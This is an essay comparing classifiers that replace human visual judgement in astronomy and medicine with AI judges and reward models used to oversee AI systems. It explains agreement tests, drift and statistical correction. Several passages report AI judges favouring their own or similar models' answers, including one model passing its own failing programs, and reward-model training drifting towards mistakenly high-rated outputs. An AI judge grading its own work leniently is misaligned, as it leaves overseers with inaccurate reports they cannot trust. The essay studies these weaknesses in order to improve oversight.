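# Replacing human visual judgement with learned classifiers: evidence from astronomy and medicine, and lessons for AI oversight

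## Human visual classification and what replaces it

Visual classification means sorting things into classes by looking at them. Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, pathologists sort tissue under a microscope by how dangerous it looks, and radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into those that call for more tests and those that don't. For most of the twentieth century, trained people did all of this by eye. Computer programs now do much of this work. Developers trained most of these programs to reproduce the classes that people had already assigned to images.

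AI developers are going through a similar change, as AI systems now do much of the rating of AI answers that people used to do. Astronomers and doctors began handing over visual classification earlier and have published a good deal about how it went.

### Judgements without a written rule

A perceptual judgement is a classification that a trained person makes by looking, without being able to state a full rule for it. Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxies from telescope surveys, relies on such judgements. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which each volunteer saw a colour picture of one galaxy and a question with a few buttons for answers. Volunteers who saw a disk and did not think it was edge-on were soon asked, "Is there any sign of a spiral arm pattern?" Those who answered yes were then asked how tightly the arms wind and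 how many there are. The spiral arm question sets no minimum length or brightness for an arm. In the main sample, 44 people classified a typical galaxy, and the galaxy's record is the share of them who gave each answer.

Pathologists make a similar visual judgement, with more at stake, when they grade a prostate biopsy, a thin core of tissue taken with a needle. The pathologist matches the tumour's growth to a set of patterns, called Gleason patterns, and uses the mix to assign a grade group from 1 to 5, which helps determine treatment. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, call this assessment "inherently subjective". In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, most discrepancies were between neighbouring patterns, 3 against 4 or 4 against 5. *Expected impact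 of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists* cites studies in which a second reading would have changed the recommended treatment for 10–13% of patients, although the pathologists in its own study agreed well.

Astronomers have tried to write down rules for classifying galaxies, and have long used measurable stand-ins for shape, such as colour. Most spiral galaxies are blue and most elliptical ones (smooth, without arms) are red, but there are exceptions. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, compared two samples of ellipticals and found signs of star formation in 18% of those that astronomers had picked by eye, but in only 5% of those selected using a set of measured properties. The measured criteria had excluded many of the star-forming ellipticals, which somebody studying star formation would want to include. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and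 colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, write that galaxies are more complicated than anything astronomers know how to express in code.

Radiologists can make informative judgements about mammograms without being able to point to the grounds for them. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each one from 0 (surely normal) to 100 (surely abnormal). For a random pair of one cancer image and one normal image, the typical specialist gave the cancer image the higher score about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones after a glimpse, but did no better than chance when asked to mark where the abnormality was. The glimpse has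 limits as a tool, though. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, and none reached the usual standard for good consistency with their own earlier scores.

### Fitting a classifier to human labels

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, connect this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we "know more than we can tell". Older automation required someone to put such knowledge into words, which machine learning avoids by inferring the link between input and output from examples.

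A learned classifier, then, is a program that sorts inputs into classes after its makers have fitted it to examples, usually examples with labels from people. It starts as a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. An image goes in and a score for each class comes out. The fitting procedure compares the scores with the label, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mismatch, and moves to the next image. After many rounds the developers try the program on labelled images that they had kept back. (People learn the job in a not so different way. The first Galaxy Zoo gave newcomers a short tutorial with pictures of each class and let them in if they got at least 12 of 15 test galaxies right.)

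Bulten and colleagues ran an open competition to grade prostate biopsies and gave entrants 10,616 digitised samples. Most of the leading teams took small patches from each very large image, ran them through a network, and combined the results. They trained the whole system to predict a single label, the biopsy's grade group, so no pathologist had to outline the tumour or explain the grade.

Such a program learns to predict a human label, the class that one or more people gave to an item. That label may differ from the ground truth, the best available independent answer. For a mammogram, the ground truth can be a biopsy result or whether the woman turns out to have cancer in the following years. Labels and ground truth are easy to confuse when reading a catalogue of predictions. Zoobot, the neural network that Walmsley and colleagues fitted to volunteers' votes, predicts the fraction of volunteers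 who would give each answer. A value of 0.6 for "featured" is a forecast that 60% of volunteers would choose that answer, not a 60% chance that the galaxy has features.

Human labels also depend on who assigns them. *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* reports on four pathologists who graded the same 425 biopsies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the two prostate specialists agreed at 0.89 and the two generalists at 0.69, while agreement between a specialist and a generalist ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. A classifier trained on the generalists' grades would have learned to grade differently. Grading errors also don't simply cancel out. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a comparison of 85 pathologists and trainees with an expert consensus, in which 22.5% of the grades were too low and 7.0% too high. Averaging more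 such grades gives a more consistent result, but one that is still too low.

The expert consensus is itself a human label, and people "can agree on a wrong classification", as Lintott and colleagues warned when they tried giving more weight to volunteers who tended to side with the majority. When a pathologist's grade was far from the classifier's prediction, several teams in the prostate competition dropped the biopsy from the training set or changed its label. This helps if the pathologist made a mistake. But a biopsy can also get a surprising grade because it is unusual, either because it fits none of the available classes or because similar cases were too rare in training for the classifier to learn. The disagreement alone is not enough to distinguish a careless grade from a careful grade of an unusual biopsy.

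### Four degrees of replacement

"Replacing human judgement" covers several arrangements, and evidence about one of them often tells little about the others.

In the mildest form of replacement, a pathologist or radiologist sees the image together with the program's suggestion and makes the final judgement. How well this works depends on what the person does with a bad suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. If a tired reader always accepts the program's suggestion, that suggestion is in practice the final judgement.

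In other systems, the machine selects which items people see. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, describe such systems for cervical smears. One scans a whole slide, about 120 fields of view, and directs the technician to 22 of them. The technician still makes the judgement, but only on the fields the machine has selected. It was unclear at the time whether this reduced sensitivity. One trial found assisted reading 8% less sensitive to precancerous changes than manual reading, while other studies found it more sensitive.

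Astronomers now use the same arrangement on a far larger scale to search for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway and Verma, 2026) describes the search through images from Euclid, a European space telescope. Neural networks scored about 68 million objects, volunteers looked at 300,000, and researchers inspected about 30,000. More than 99% of the objects were never seen by a person, although people graded every lens in the final catalogue. The companion paper, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (2026), still ranks inspection by experts as the most reliable way to recognise a lens from images alone. But experts can't recognise a lens they are never shown, so *Euclid DR1 Strong Lens Catalogue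 (ECLIPSE)* (Lines and Holloway, 2026) also marks random samples, which the team used to estimate how many lenses the search had missed.

A third arrangement is found mainly in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, with a procedure for settling disagreements. A classifier can replace one of the two radiologists, so a person still looks at each image. The clinic also keeps a useful running record of where the two readings differ, which it would lose with a single reader, human or machine.

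Finally, the machine may decide alone. One of the smear systems in Khalbuss and colleagues' account scored each slide and archived the negative ones without any human review. Galaxy catalogues have also come to rely on machine classification alone, because there are too many galaxies for people to classify. Euclid's November 2026 release will cover some 900 million galaxies, according to Euclid UK's *UK astronomers help Euclid capture our sharpest ever panoramas of the Universe*. Walmsley and colleagues estimate that all the Galaxy Zoo projects of the previous 15 years had covered at most about 2 million. Their own catalogue of 380,000 galaxies includes 184,395 that are fainter or smaller than the ones they showed to volunteers. They had no labels for these galaxies, so they make no claim about accuracy and report only that the results looked about as good as the rest when experts checked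 some by eye.

### Error rates, thresholds and drift

A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. Screening also has a recall rate, which is the share of people whom the clinic calls back for further tests.

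Suppose 1,000 people come for breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. The table gives invented but plausible results for one classifier in three situations.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Original threshold, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, of 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Healthy people flagged, of 990 | 99 | 198 | 101 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% | 89.8% |
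| Recall rate | 10.7% | 20.7% | 10.7% |

Lowering the threshold finds one more cancer and wrongly flags 99 more healthy people. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed cancer and a false alarm each do. Walmsley and colleagues give the same advice to users of their galaxy catalogue, where the stakes are lower and a higher threshold gives a purer but smaller sample. The percentage of right answers is a poor guide when positives are rare, because a program that classified everyone as healthy would be right 99% of the time here without finding any cancers.

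The last column of the table shows drift, a change after validation in the inputs, the classifier or the meaning of the labels that alters the classifier's error rates. Here the clinic has bought a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the classifier now misses four cancers instead of two. It still flags 107 people, so staff would see no change in the recall rate. They might notice that the callbacks yield six cancers instead of eight, but with numbers this small, a difference of two can easily be luck.

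A software update can do the same damage even if the scanner stays the same. The labels can change too. Successive Galaxy Zoo campaigns revised their questions and the permitted answers, including those on spiral arms (*A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model*, 2026), so a program that fits the old votes perfectly may be answering a question that volunteers are no longer asked.

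A published error rate also depends on what counts as the truth. A representative program from the prostate competition detected tumour with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 92.9%. These figures are very good, but they measure agreement with the panels of specialists who had decided which biopsies contained tumour.

### Human evaluators of AI and their replacements

Developers of AI systems also face a sorting problem, because a language model can produce many answers to a question and someone has to judge which are good. "Helpful" and "well argued", like the spiral arms of a galaxy, are hard to define with written rules, so developers began by asking people. An evaluator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

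People are too slow to do this for every answer that a model produces in training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a program that imitates the human preferences and whose score they then use to train another model. In the usual form the reward model gives each answer a single number r, and the fitting procedure adjusts it so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

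matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 2 points means that a person would choose A about 88% of the time. The resemblance to Zoobot is close. Both programs output a forecast of what people would say, and both inherit the gap between that and the truth.

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of a human evaluator. The developer gives it an output and written instructions, and it returns a grade or a preference, often with reasons. It need not imitate a particular set of ratings. AI judges now do much of the grading, both during training and in tests of finished models. They can fill any of the roles that classifiers fill in science: writing a critique for a human evaluator to consider, choosing which few of a million transcripts a person will read, serving as a second rater, or deciding alone.

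Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI outputs that people can no longer judge well or cheaply enough on their own. Some outputs are now so long or technical that a human evaluator can't judge them well at any price. Examples of these methods include having one model look for flaws in another's work, or having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Most of them put an AI system between the output and the person responsible for it.

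What did astronomers and doctors learn about noticing drift, unusual cases and skill loss, and does it apply to AI systems that grade other AI systems? Skill loss is a decline in how well a person does a task unaided after working with a machine that does it. It affects the other two problems because the people who would notice a drifting classifier, or supply new labels to correct it, have often stopped doing the task every day.

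The comparison between Zoobot and a reward model is limited by one difference. Zoobot's scores have no effect on the galaxies it classifies, whereas developers use a reward model's scores to change the system it scores. That system's outputs therefore drift towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including outputs it rates highly by mistake.

The other difference is that doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. A woman whose cancer was missed may come back with a lump, or the next screening may find it. Brennan and colleagues could therefore include mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Astronomers seldom get such later confirmation of a galaxy's shape. Whether people find out that an AI output was wrong depends on the task. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof line by line, but bad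 advice that reads well may never lead to an event that anybody traces back to it.

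## Agreement between classifiers and human labels

Researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its answers with human labels on items it did not see in training. These studies are easy to run because the labels often exist already, and they are possible even where no later event reveals the right answer. Because human labels are the standard, a high score shows only that the classifier answers as people would on items like those in the test.

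### From volunteer votes to Zoobot

Collecting about 40 votes per galaxy was slow, and Galaxy Zoo's catalogues came out 3.5 to 5 years after the telescope data. In 2015 Dieleman, Willett and Dambre described a neural network that predicted the volunteers' votes from the pictures. It won the Galaxy Challenge, a public competition, and Walmsley and colleagues credit it with introducing deep learning (fitting networks with many layers) to astronomy.

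Zoobot does the same job after far more training. Its developers trained it on about 100 million volunteer answers from earlier surveys, and it learned to reduce a galaxy image to a list of numbers describing the visible features. To adapt it to Euclid, they left that part of the model unchanged and trained only a simple last step, which turns the numbers into predicted votes. This takes far fewer new labels than training a new model from scratch.

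The new labels came from 9,976 volunteers, who gave 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 Euclid galaxies. The team showed most galaxies to only five volunteers each. Five votes make a rough label (a galaxy with three votes for "smooth" could easily have got two or four from five other people), but the team expected the network to learn more from many rough labels than from a few precise ones. For testing, they picked 3,500 galaxies at random and showed each to 25 volunteers. In March 2025 they published the resulting catalogue for Q1, Euclid's first quick data release.

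For each question Zoobot outputs one positive number per possible answer. Write α for the number belonging to one answer and A for the sum over all the answers to that question. Then

predicted share of votes: m = α / A

variance of that share: m(1 − m) / (A + 1)

If Zoobot outputs 6 for "smooth" and 4 for "featured", it predicts that 60% of volunteers would say "smooth", give or take about 15 percentage points. If it outputs 60 and 40, the prediction is still 60%, but the margin shrinks to about 5 points. This distinguishes a galaxy that would reliably split the volunteers from one whose votes Zoobot can't predict well.

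### How closely Zoobot matches the volunteers

Walmsley and colleagues first turned the votes into single classes and looked at galaxies where more than 80% of volunteers had agreed. For these galaxies, Zoobot's accuracy was above 99% on 7 of the 13 questions and at least 95% on the rest. These figures are impressive, but they exclude the galaxies that divided volunteers and so only show how Zoobot performs on those that people find easy.

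Results on the full test set were more mixed, partly because of chance. If half of all possible volunteers would call a galaxy featured, the majority view among the 25 who saw it is a matter of chance, and even an ideal predictor will often fail to match it. The team simulated an ideal predictor by drawing 25 new votes for each galaxy from its recorded vote share. They measured Zoobot's shortfall against this predictor as a 30% relative error, and attributed most of it to a slight bias towards "featured".

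The Zoobot team also compared the predicted vote shares with the real ones, which avoids forcing a split vote into one class. Predictions were typically within 10 percentage points. They were best on whether a disk is edge-on (4 points off) and worst on counting spiral arms (17 points off for two-armed spirals). When opinion is evenly divided, the vote share from 25 voters has a standard deviation of 10 points, so some of the apparent error comes from random variation in the votes. The team did not report errors for questions about artefacts, such as ghost images caused by reflections inside the telescope, because the 3,500 test galaxies included too few examples.

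The volunteers and the model behind the catalogue were also given slightly different images. Volunteers could switch between three versions of each picture, including one processed to bring out faint outer structure. The model received only the colour version.

### The galaxies that no volunteer saw

Nearly half of the catalogue's 380,111 galaxies (184,395) are fainter or smaller ones that volunteers never saw. To be shown to volunteers, a galaxy had to be bright enough or cover more than 1,200 pixels. The team lowered the size limit to 700 pixels for the catalogue.

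The higher limit was a subjective choice, made partly to keep volunteers interested, since small galaxies often look like featureless blobs and a long run of them might drive people away. It was not an estimate of where Zoobot stops working, and the model may do well below it. Walmsley and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might: less detailed images could be easier to classify, the pixel counts are imprecise, and Zoobot had trained on similar images from other surveys. These reasons are plausible, but none is a measurement of how well Zoobot performs on galaxies below the limit. Showing a few hundred of these galaxies to 25 volunteers each would provide much of the missing evidence.

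The catalogue marks the affected galaxies in a separate column so that users can exclude them. Later users of data tend to drop caveats of this kind. Mas-Buitrago, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid*, used the catalogue to study how the shapes of galaxies vary with their surroundings in 71 galaxy clusters, and describe it as giving "robust visual morphology measurements" for all 380,111 galaxies. They do address a related problem, the absence of the very smallest and faintest galaxies. Their main comparison, between the crowded centres of clusters and the outskirts, would also still hold if an error affected both places equally. It would be less reliable if Zoobot's errors depend on apparent size and the galaxies in the two places differ in size. The agreement figures stop at the limit, so they can't be used to check this.

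### When pathologists disagree

A galaxy at least has many voters. A prostate biopsy usually gets its grade from one pathologist or a small panel, and pathologists often disagree. Raw agreement is hard to interpret here, because two people who each call 90% of biopsies benign at random will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use a measure that discounts luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

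If the two readers in this example agree on 91% of biopsies, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Grades have an order, so studies of grading often use a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose labels it is compared with. Of the four pathologists who graded the same 425 biopsies, the two specialists agreed closely with each other but much less with the two generalists. A program that graded exactly like one of the specialists would look excellent when compared with the other specialist's labels, but worse than an ordinary pathologist when compared with the generalists' labels. The specialists are probably right more often, but their agreement with each other doesn't prove it.

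When human labels contain errors, ranking programs by their agreement with those labels can place a program that copies the errors above one that is always correct. Suppose each pathologist grades 80% of biopsies correctly. A perfect program would match any one of them on only 80% of biopsies, whereas a program that had learned to reproduce one pathologist's grades, errors included, might match that pathologist on 95%. Once a program agrees with pathologists about as well as they agree with each other, a further rise in agreement may mean that its grades have become more accurate or that it reproduces more of the pathologists' errors, such as a tendency to grade too low.

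Panels of specialists are the usual remedy, though they don't remove any bias the specialists share. Reducing a panel's opinions to one grade also discards the record of which biopsies the specialists disagreed on. Predicting the full distribution of answers, as Zoobot does, would keep that record. This might suit grading well, because a biopsy that would split specialists evenly between two grades needs different handling from one they would all agree on.

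Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement. If a program agrees with pathologists much less than they agree with each other, either the program is wrong or it is detecting something they overlook, and somebody should find out which before using it.

### The alternative annotator test

Developers who want an AI judge to replace human evaluators face the same difficulty. People disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, so no judge can match them all, and a raw figure such as "70% agreement" could be good or bad. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose using the disagreement itself as the yardstick. Their test asks whether a model matches a group of people about as well as one of the group's own members does. It works like this:

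1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the model.
2. The tester sets one person aside; call her Ann. For each item the tester counts how many of the other people gave the same label as Ann and how many gave the same label as the model. Whichever has more matches wins the item, and a tie counts as a success for both.
3. This gives two shares: the items on which the model won or tied, and the items on which Ann won or tied.
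4. A t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The tester repeats this with each of the other people set aside, and corrects for having run several tests at once. A model that passes against at least half of the people passes overall.

For tasks where people write a number or a text, a measure of closeness takes the place of counting matches.

Suppose the model wins 15 of 100 items, Ann wins 20 and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 80% and Ann's is 85%. The model passes against Ann with an allowance of 0.2 (t is about −2.5) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (t is about −0.8).

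The result depends a good deal on ε, the allowance the test gives the model. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. This makes sense for budgeting, but it gives the model the largest allowance against the best annotators, often in the fields where mistakes do the most harm. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. "The model can replace annotators" therefore means that the model is close enough given what we'd save, and readers need to know ε to interpret the claim.

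At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets, under at least one way of prompting it. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two conversations with AI systems, which is close to what AI judges do in practice. Pairs of experts agreed on 66% of those choices. GPT-4o, when simply asked for its choice, matched the majority of experts on 68%, but it did not pass against any of the three experts.

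In one medical dataset, six undergraduates had scored photographs of skin lesions for features that can point to melanoma. Two of the four models that could process images passed overall. When the scores were split by feature, all the models passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as a lopsided outline or an irregular border. A pass on this dataset supports replacing students who score photographs, but is not evidence for or against replacing dermatologists.

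### Agreement figures for newer judges

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which large projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, measures the agreement within these panels, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that the replacement adds no more than 10% to the disagreement. For example, if people agree at 0.60 on a chance-corrected scale, agreement in the mixed panels may fall to 0.56 but no lower.

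They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Under the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, the pass rate was 47%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The table gives its agreement figures on five of them under the standard prompt.

| Dataset | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
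|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |

On the first three datasets, the panel became more consistent when the model replaced a person. The drops on the last two understate how much the model disagreed with people, because only two of the three pairs in a panel of two people and a model include the model. A fall from 0.90 to 0.57 therefore means that the model agreed with people at only about 0.4. On Persuasion it hardly agreed with them at all. No model passed on either of these two datasets.

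Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of the datasets in which people choose between AI-generated outputs. The paper reports that a judge answering at random can start to pass the test once human agreement drops below 0.1, because the margin grows as people disagree more. It recommends running the test only at 0.2 or above. This is a problem for AI oversight, which usually relies on preferences between outputs. If people barely agree on which output is better, a judge needs very little skill to match them as well as another person would.

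### Judges that share errors with the systems they grade

Zoobot has no connection with the galaxies it classifies. An AI judge may be the same model as the one whose answer it grades, or a close relative trained on similar text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, compares their choices with human labels and with those of unrelated judges. Most of the judges chose answers from their own model or model family more often than this comparison would predict. (Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer answers more than people did.)

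Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for self-preference in a task where opinion should play no part. Judges had to decide whether programs written by various models would pass particular tests, and the researchers could check the answers by running the programs. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass a failing program that it had written itself as one written by an unrelated model. The next highest ratio was about 6, and several judges showed no such bias. Still, GPT-5's results show that high average accuracy can hide a large bias in the case that matters most to anyone using GPT-5 to grade GPT-5.

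A language model that judges answers may vote for its own wrong ones because it recognises and favours its own work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out a simpler possibility. A model's wrong answers tend to be on questions that are hard for it, and it may be a poor judge of any answer to those questions. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still voted for it. It often did. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35%, but this was only 6.5 points more than it gave another model's wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the preference disappeared. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

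This is good evidence that concerns about models favouring their own writing are overstated, but the judge is still least reliable on the answers that most need checking. If a model misreads a question when answering it and again when grading, it will accept its own wrong answer even without any bias towards its own writing.

Using a judge from another company helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a variant of κ. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only the overlap beyond that. It also accounts for whether the two models pick the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

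Nine AI judges marked answers from a range of models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67%. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

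Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They describe this as a correlation. Today's models are far stronger than the ones they tested, and if the trend has continued, a panel of judges from several companies offers less protection against shared mistakes than it would if the judges erred independently. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it.

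### From agreeing like a person to replacing one

All this work rests on the inference that a classifier can replace a person if it agrees with people as well as another person would. One of the datasets in *AltRA-Test* consists of small photographs whose correct classes are known, and people classified 94% of them correctly on average. The test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and rejected all 36 that were less accurate. This is decent evidence that agreement is a good guide to accuracy when each item has one right answer, people usually find it, and the test items resemble those the classifier will be used on.

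Agreement with human labels can mislead when the cases that matter are rare. SummEval includes expert scores for whether a news summary is consistent with the article, and 89% of those scores are 5 out of 5. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the weakest of the six models passed on this question because it also gave mostly fives, while better models failed. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that always answered "5" would pass, even though it would never catch an inconsistent summary, which is the purpose of the scoring. Their proposed correction gives rare labels more weight, which helps if the sample contains enough of them. If 1 in 100 outputs is dangerous, a random test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Zoobot's test set had the same problem with telescope artefacts.

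Averaging can also hide the judgements of a minority of people. Omar and colleagues used a collection of AI conversations that people of different backgrounds had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed when they required a model to pass within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Errors that people and classifiers share are harder to deal with, because an agreement study counts them as successes. The arms of a distant spiral galaxy may be too blurred to see, so volunteers vote "smooth", Zoobot predicts that they will, and its score goes up. Walmsley and colleagues say that their catalogue describes how galaxies appear, with no correction for distance or apparent size. Astronomers can model how distance blurs an image and allow for it. Whatever leads both people and AI judges to prefer confidently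 stated wrong answers is much harder to allow for. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with its human annotators.

These tests replace one person among several with a model, but developers usually replace everyone, for every item. The model's biases then affect every label, whereas one person's biases affect only the items they label and are partly offset by other people's. Suppose astronomers want to know what share of 10,000 galaxies is featured, and the estimate for each galaxy is off by 10 points at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving the overall share off by about 0.1 points. If a classifier also overestimates by 2 points on average, the share is off by about 2 points however many galaxies they add. Running the same model three times doesn't restore the variety lost by replacing several people. A modest set of fresh human labels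 can correct the bias, provided that someone still collects them.

Finally, an agreement figure applies only to the kind of input in the sample used to measure it. The Zoobot catalogue has a column marking galaxies that fall outside that range, but a hospital that changes scanners may not notice that its new images do. AI developers routinely check a judge against people on existing models' answers, then use it to grade a new model whose answers are longer, more polished or wrong in new ways. Omar and colleagues found that every text judge passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasion, so a judge that passes on one task can fail on another.

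## Correcting a classifier with a small sample of human labels

After an agreement study, developers often stop using the human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which experts rate a convenient sample, the AI judge matches them well enough, and the judge then works alone. But people can also use the human labels to measure how far off the machine's labels are on average, and then correct the machine's overall figure with a short formula. This requires people to keep labelling, but only a small share of the items.

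### Estimating a rate from an imperfect test

Epidemiologists have long had this problem with screening tests. To learn how common a disease is, they can test many people and count the positives. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that this count is a bad estimate, and gave the adjustment. The positives are a mixture of sick people whom the test caught and healthy people whom it wrongly flagged:

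observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives what statisticians now call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 20% of the population is positive. Of every 100 people, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 positives and wrongly flags 24 of the 80 negatives, giving an apparent rate of 42%. The formula corrects this to (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6, or 20%.

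The raw rate can also be too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same two error rates for an AI judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. The judge's raw score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above that. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 90% would score 60% and 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

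The correction depends on knowing the error rates. Suppose the specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and nobody notices. The classifier now flags 32 of the 80 negatives, and the observed rate rises to 50%. Using the old specificity in the formula gives 0.20 / 0.6, or 33%. The true rate has not changed, but the corrected rate has risen from 20% to 33%, which could easily be mistaken for a real increase. The drift has moved the corrected rate by 13 points and the raw rate by only 8, because the formula divides every error in the observed rate by 0.6.

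That divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. When J is 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that a corrected rate below 0 or above 1 is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Checking for such rates is useful and needs no more labels, but it would not have caught the drift above, since 33% is a possible rate.

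Sensitivity and specificity must also be estimated, usually from a sample that both people and the classifier have labelled. With 200 random labels in the example, about 40 positive and 160 negative, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even with unlimited machine labels. Averaging the 200 human labels without using the classifier gives a margin of 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected machine estimate to do better than the human labels alone. At that level, the machine helps only when the true rate is near 50%.

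### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The classifier labels a large set of items and people label a small random sample, which the classifier labels as well. Then

estimate = average machine label on the large set + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample

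The first term is precise because it averages over so many items, but it may be biased. If the classifier reports 2 points too much on average, the first term will average 2 points above the human rate. The second term will average −2 points, because it measures the same bias with the sign reversed. The sum is therefore right on average, however poor the classifier is. Survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

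How much a classifier helps depends on the random error that remains. With n human labels and N machine labels,

variance of the estimate = (variance of human − machine) / n + (variance of machine label) / N

With human labels alone, the variance would be (variance of human label) / n. Since N is large, using the classifier reduces this variance if the differences vary less than the human labels do.

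Suppose people have labelled 1,000 items and a classifier has labelled 100,000. The true rate is 20%, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of all items and misses 3% of all items, so its estimate is 20 + 5 − 3 = 22%. In the human sample, the classifier will typically have 50 false positives and 30 false negatives. The average difference between the human and classifier labels is then (30 − 50) / 1,000, or −2 points, and adding this to 22% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

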